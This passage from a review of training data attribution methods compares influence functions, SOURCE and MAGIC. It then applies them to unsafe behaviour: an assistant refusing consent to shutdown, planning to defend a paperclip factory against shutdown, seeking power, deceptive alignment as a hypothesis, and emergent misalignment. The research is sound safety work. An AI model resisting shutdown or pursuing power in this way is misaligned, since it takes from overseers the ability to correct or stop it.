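The group ran two more tests aimed at the weaknesses of influence functions. In the first, it corrupted 30% of the labels or target values in two datasets and trained for only three epochs. SOURCE did best, and influence functions did worse than TracIn, which they had beaten on well-trained models. The ranking was the same for linear models stopped after three epochs. Linear models don't have the many optima that networks do, so this result isolates the effect of stopping early. SOURCE's lead shrank as training continued.

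The other test used two training stages. One network learned from digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then from digits rotated by 30 degrees. Another learned from cartoons, photographs and sketches, then from paintings. Each method estimated how the first-stage data affected the final model's answers on second-stage test images. SOURCE again scored highest, and in these difficult settings its scores from one model typically beat the other methods' averages over ten models. This is the closest the paper comes to pretraining followed by fine-tuning, though both stages had the same task and differed only in the style of the images.

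LDS uses random subsets, but an investigator usually cares about the few most influential examples. The group therefore took 100 correctly classified test examples from each of four tasks. For each test example, they deleted the highest-scoring training examples and retrained. Deleting the training examples SOURCE scored highest caused more misclassifications than deleting those scored highest by any other method, including on CIFAR-10.

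Every method did much worse at predicting the effect of removing a single training example, probably because of noise in retraining. When the group solved linear and logistic regression exactly, so that retraining involved no randomness, influence functions predicted the effects of single removals well.

### Randomness and very long runs

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that this randomness should be studied too, because removing an example can change the spread of outcomes as well as the average. In a small regression task, they found a data point whose removal shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run. On MNIST, they used influence functions to choose examples whose removal would reduce the variation between runs, and retraining confirmed that it did. SOURCE estimates only the average effect, and the standard LDS checks only averages,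 so neither is designed to detect such changes.

They also proved that the unrolled estimate approaches the influence function as training continues. The theorem requires a suitably decaying learning rate and a run that settles at a local minimum. The training example's gradient must also have no component in perfectly flat directions, where its effect on the parameters would otherwise grow without limit. SOURCE's formulas have the same limit. As K grows, exp(−ηKσ) goes to zero, and the contribution factor approaches 1/σ wherever the curvature is positive. The theorem is a better justification for influence functions than the classical one because it does not need a unique optimum.

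On a dataset about the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two estimates reached about 90% late in training. This result comes from one small regression task, but it fits SOURCE's shrinking lead on linear models. Unrolling should matter most when training stops early or changes datasets partway through.

### Exact unrolling with MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) showed how much accuracy the approximations lose. It computes the exact derivative of a query's loss with respect to each training example's weight. To save memory, it stores a limited number of training states and recomputes the others as it works backward.

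When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10, MAGIC's predictions had an LDS of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned by training a small set of added weights, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the other methods did no better than chance. The scores fell as the share of removed data rose toward 20%, because a derivative is most accurate for small changes.

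Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC estimates how one particular model, with its initialization and data order fixed, would have turned out with different data. SOURCE averages over batch orders and does not use the exact steps at which an example appeared. Quirke and colleagues followed MAGIC's setup for GPT-2 and found MAGIC far more accurate than SOURCE. Some of that gap comes from SOURCE's approximations, and some probably comes from the difference in what the two methods estimate.

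MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation per query as training the model, which is manageable for one query but not for hundreds. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by processing weighted combinations of queries and then reconstructing the individual scores. The paper's two methods beat the available alternatives at the same compute budget on ResNet-9 and on a language model with 92 million parameters.

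A single query can also cover a whole benchmark. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens by training weights added to it, then used MAGIC to find the tokens that most improved its score on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, while retraining without a random 10% raised it by 0.003.

MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training recipes are not. Ilyas and Engstrom's simplest remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then cannot attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

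### Errors that build up over a run

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, examined where such estimates go wrong. They studied SGD-influence, an older unrolling method whose formula assumes plain SGD even when the developer used AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models. To measure an example's true effect, they left it out of a single update, replayed the rest of the run, and recorded the change in loss. They then derived a version of SGD-influence that follows AdamW's updates. The table gives the rank correlations between the estimates and the measured effects for two language models, at the lowest and highest learning rates they tried.

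| Model and learning rate | Formula for SGD | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| GPT-2, 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |

Matching the optimizer helped in every case, but 0.276 is still a weak correlation. In tests on MNIST, most of the remaining error came from estimating the parameter change to first order. That error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps left in the run. Estimates were nearly perfect for examples used just before training ended and worst for those used early, where investigators have the most reason to use unrolling.

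Deng and colleagues did not test SOURCE or MAGIC. SOURCE adjusts for Adam, so the optimizer mismatch does not directly apply to it, but it is also a first-order method and adds averaging within segments. MAGIC is first-order too, and its high scores show that first-order estimates can be accurate when the derivative is exact and training is smooth.

### Use on large language models

No one appears to have published a run of SOURCE on a large language model's full pipeline, from pretraining through fine-tuning. The largest model in the original paper was GPT-2, and Quirke and colleagues, who released the first open-source implementation in 2026, also validated it only on a GPT-2 fine-tuning run. Bae and colleagues warn that gradients and curvature may change drastically while a large transformer is pretraining, which would undermine the assumption that they stay constant within a segment.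 Using more segments would help but require more computation. Even with six checkpoints, searching a whole pretraining corpus would take roughly as much computation as six pretraining runs. The developers of models such as Llama and Qwen release only the final checkpoint, so for these models outsiders can apply SOURCE or MAGIC only to fine-tuning they do themselves.

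## What influence scores show about unsafe behavior

When a chatbot objects to being shut down, its answer fits many explanations. The model may be repeating a passage from its training data, imitating a kind of character that appears there, or reasoning that it cannot pursue a goal once it is off. Grosse and colleagues also mention deceptive alignment, in which a model gives the answers people expect from a harmless AI without sharing their values. They thought this very unlikely for the models of 2023 but hard to rule out from outputs alone. Each explanation suggests a different remedy and a different prediction about how a more capable model would behave.

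The most influential training sequences can help distinguish between these explanations. If a model spliced its answer together from pieces of its training data, the top sequences should contain statements nearly identical to that answer, according to Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, a summary of the 2023 study. If the top sequences share only a theme with the answer, the model has probably learned something more general.

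### The shutdown query

Grosse and colleagues computed influence scores for four pretrained models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. In their best-known query, a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses, saying that it enjoys living and learning.

For the 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 sequences all shared short strings of words with the query but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One described Anglican churches in the American colonies that were used to "existing under their own authority". Another was about an Israeli coalition government with "no right to continue existing".

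The results for the 52-billion-parameter model were very different. The most influential sequence was a science fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, is sorry that its crew cannot stay. The next was about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. These passages share few words with the query, but both involve survival or parting.

Other queries followed the same pattern. For a word problem about selling clips, a top sequence for the smallest model came from a lawsuit over the clips on an elevator, while one for the largest model explained how to average the number of friends people have. The thematic matches came mostly from the middle layers of the network. In another query, the assistant said its goal was to become superintelligent to "survive and thrive". When the group calculated influence using only the upper third of the layers, the top sequence was about businesses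 that must "survive and thrive". When they used only the middle third, the top sequence was an article on machines that resist being switched off.

People easily find themes in a list of passages, so these readings need a check. Grosse and colleagues asked crowdworkers to describe how the most influential sequences related to seven queries. The workers found most of the sequences relevant, but asking people to interpret a relationship encourages them to find one. A translation test is more convincing. The researchers took the ten English sequences with the most influence on the shutdown query and measured their influence on Korean and Turkish versions of it. The influence was negligible in the smallest model and grew with model size, and shared words cannot explain that growth.

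### How widely the influence spreads

In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. That share is large, but 1% of 5 million sequences is still 50,000. The measure is also crude because it ignores negative scores. If many sequences affect the answer in random directions and their effects mostly cancel out, counting only the positive ones makes the influence look more spread out than it is.

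An influence score of 1 means that one more copy of the training sequence would multiply the probability of the whole completion by about 2.7. None of the eight queries plotted for the 52-billion-parameter model had a sequence with a score above 1, and scores above 0.1, which correspond to an increase of about 11%, were rare. Grosse and colleagues concluded that these completions came from the combined effect of many examples.

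Low scores do not rule out memorization. To check that their search could detect it, the group ran six queries containing famous passages, and the top results always included the exact text. But the top score was only 0.452 for the Gettysburg Address and 0.009 for the first sentence of *Anna Karenina*. This is probably because the score measures the effect of adding one more copy, which is small when the training data already contain many.

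The content of the top sequences is therefore better evidence against copying than their scores. Apart from famous quotations and prompts designed to elicit memorized text, Grosse and colleagues found no clear case of the assistant copying a sentence or the flow of ideas in a paragraph. They searched data filtered by shared words, where copies should be easiest to find.

### The effect of word order

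The group also noticed that word order affected influence. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", the influential sequences mentioned the office before the name George Washington. To test this, they invented the fact that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. The prompt described the office, and the completion was the name. They wrote various training sequences and computed how much each would influence the completion.

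Reworded sentences kept their influence as long as the name came after the description. When the name came first, the influence fell sharply, and removing the description did not lower it further. The remaining influence came from the words "Zorald Pfaff" alone, so the model had not learned the fact from the reversed sentence.

The order of the text also mattered for translation. For a query that translated English into Mandarin, a training sequence with the English text first had an influence score of 0.116. The same sequence with the languages swapped scored 0.030, little more than the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

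Grosse and colleagues suggest an explanation. A transformer's lower layers begin processing the words it has received, and its upper layers form detailed predictions of the next word. Training on a sentence that begins with "George Washington" mainly changes how the lower layers represent the name, but the query requires the upper layers to produce it.

Influence functions describe only small changes around the trained parameters, so full training might still overcome the effect. The next month, in *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues reported the same asymmetry after actual fine-tuning. They fine-tuned models on invented facts of the form "A is B" and then prompted them with B. The models gave the correct A no higher probability than a random name. The asymmetry is therefore not just an artifact of the influence approximation, although fine-tuning on a few invented facts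 differs from pretraining, where a fact may appear in both orders.

### Imitation or planning?

In two other queries, the assistant played the part of a dangerous AI. In the first, it was asked to plan paperclip production like a superintelligent agent, and its plan included defending the factory against attempts to shut it down. In the second, it was asked about its goals and answered that it wanted more power and resources. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential training sequences for both queries were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Many of those for the first query discussed the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment about an AI that pursues a harmless goal to a disastrous extreme.

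Grosse and colleagues inferred that the assistant was imitating behavior described in the training data. They would have expected some influential sequences to be about complex plans if its answers had come from planning, but they found none. Since imitation was enough to explain the answers, they saw no need to assume anything more sophisticated.

They called this only weak evidence against planning, because a general ability to plan might draw on so many examples that none would score highly. The examples that did score highly are also hard to interpret. The article on machines that resist being switched off explains that a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. A model could learn from this article to imitate a fictional AI, or it could learn the argument and apply it, and the article might rank highly either way.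 The scores make word-for-word copying unlikely, but they are much less useful for distinguishing imitation from learned reasoning.

The inference is also limited because the scores describe pretrained models, not the fine-tuned assistant that gave the answers. The assistant was larger too, and Grosse and colleagues were unsure whether their conclusions applied to it because the influential sequences changed so much with model size.

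### Tracing emergent misalignment

At MATS, Grosse's research stream now aims to improve attribution methods and apply them to out-of-context reasoning and emergent misalignment. In out-of-context reasoning, a model uses information from its training data that is absent from the prompt. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, leads it to behave badly in unrelated situations.

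Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, traced emergent misalignment with a modified influence function. A standard query concerns the probability of one particular answer, so incidental words in the answer can affect the scores. Their method measures a trait instead. It replaces the log-probability with

f(θ) = v · a(x, θ),

where a(x, θ) is the model's internal activation on a test input x, and v is a direction in activation space that represents a trait such as "evil". The rest of the influence formula stays the same.

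One test answer encouraged violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions linked it to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence linked it to data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

The main experiment used four datasets, one each for extreme opinions, wrong medical advice, insecure code and faulty math solutions. Half the examples in each dataset were harmless. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on the datasets, ranked the examples, removed those at one end of the ranking and fine-tuned again. A separate language model rated the resulting models for evil and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

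In every setting, removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the bad trait, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top 10–20% of examples could make a model worse than training on the whole dataset. For insecure code, Kowal and colleagues report that the evil score rose from about 1% to about 10%.

They also tested two cheaper methods, which they derive as approximations to Concept Influence. The times below exclude the work of estimating the curvature.

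| Method | How it scores a training example | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Effect on the probability of a test answer | 1,161 s |
| Concept Influence | Effect on the trait's activation for a test input | 1,170 s |
| Projection Difference | Trait's activation on the training answer, minus its activation on the model's own answer | 142 s |
| Vector Filter | Trait's activation on the training answer | 57 s |

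The group's most striking result on ordinary data came from Vector Filter. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Base on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations, about 2–3% of which are toxic. Training on all the data raised the model's score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same benchmark score, with an evil score of 0.8.

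This is good evidence for filtering data by a model's activations, but not for influence functions. Vector Filter uses no gradients and no Hessian, and it does not estimate what training on an example would change. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions when the group kept more than 10% of the data. It did slightly worse when the group kept very little, though that difference was within the error bars. Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful data in the math dataset, where the bad examples look nothing like the evil answers in the test.

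### Do the top examples contain the relevant property?

An investigator who reads the top examples assumes they matter because of what they have in common with the query. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested this assumption with small GPT-2-style models. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences they could identify as having a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact. They kept the queries that only the first model got right and checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the property.

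Results varied widely by property. With the best method, up to 86% of the top ten results had the property for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% did for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, the best method reached 35% on a general corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. BM25, a standard keyword search, found the reflexives perfectly but did worse than the best influence method on most other properties. The influence rankings also used the difference between a sentence's influence on a right answer and on a wrong one, and investigators often don't have both answers to compare.

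Many of the other top sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences named only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France. Such sentences may help, since removing the identified evidence for the facts lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 percentage points. Other results looked like errors. About a fifth were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably ranked highly because the researchers scaled all gradients to the same length.

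Influence scores are higher for relevant data on average, at least in small models, but a top-ten list often leaves out the direct evidence. That weakens the inference from the role-playing queries, because the articles on AI risk may have ranked highly for some feature other than the behavior they describe.

### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting

A more practical test is to change the influential examples and retrain. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, using four open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They studied abstention, declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They ranked the fine-tuning examples with EK-FAC, changed the 2.5% at one end of the ranking or the other, and fine-tuned again from the same base model with the examples in the same order.

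Changing the weight of the highest-scoring examples had weak and inconsistent effects on abstention. Doubling their weight should have increased it and deleting them should have reduced it, but the effects sometimes went the wrong way. Other weights did not help. But when Luo and colleagues kept the selected questions and rewrote the answers, abstention rose or fell as intended. The change was larger and lasted longer than when they rewrote random examples.

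They repeated the test with refusals of harmful requests, using the 7-billion-parameter model. Higher numbers in the table mean safer behavior on two benchmarks.

| Change to the fine-tuning data | WildJailbreak, harmful prompts | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.841 |
| Delete the highest-scoring examples | 0.784 | 0.825 |
| Double their weight | 0.779 | 0.816 |
| Rewrite their answers to be safer | 0.880 | 0.859 |
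| Rewrite random answers to be safer | 0.795 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite their answers to be less safe | 0.334 | 0.416 |
| Rewrite random answers to be less safe | 0.346 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of examples that supposedly promote refusal made the model slightly less safe. Rewriting answers worked, but choosing them by influence did not always matter. On WildJailbreak, rewriting random answers to be less safe reduced safety almost as much as rewriting those chosen by influence. Rewriting answers to be safer also lowered the score on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals, from 0.516 to 0.252. Luo and colleagues attribute this drop to excessive refusal, but that cannot fully explain it, because rewriting the same answers to be less safe also gave 0.252.

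The success of rewriting answers suggests that influence scores can identify the questions where a new answer will have the most effect. It does not confirm the formula's predictions about the original answers, because rewriting an answer changes its gradient. The weak results from deletion also fit the finding that influence usually spreads over many examples. Kowal and colleagues had an easier task, since half of each dataset was bad by design. Better scores may help too. In the biosecurity test by Quirke and colleagues, deleting the tokens chosen by MAGIC, the exact unrolling method, had a much larger effect than deleting random ones.

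### Disagreement between methods

Attribution methods can also give different results for the same question. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models and five tasks. Between them, the methods used gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from a separate model, and shared words.

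Agreement was low between methods that used different kinds of information. In one test, Schoenegger and Roth used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time, and accuracy was consistently above 75% only when the two methods used the same kind of information.

Even that figure may overstate the agreement, because the test fits a separate weight for each query and the weight can be negative. A method that ranked every document in reverse order would therefore count as agreeing perfectly. The rankings from influence functions had almost no correlation with those from simpler gradient comparisons, yet each predicted the other well in this test.

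Schoenegger and Roth did not test which method was right, so their results are not evidence against influence functions in particular. The results do mean that a text search that takes little compute is a poor substitute for an influence calculation. They also create a risk that someone investigating safety could try several methods and report only the one that supports a preferred explanation.
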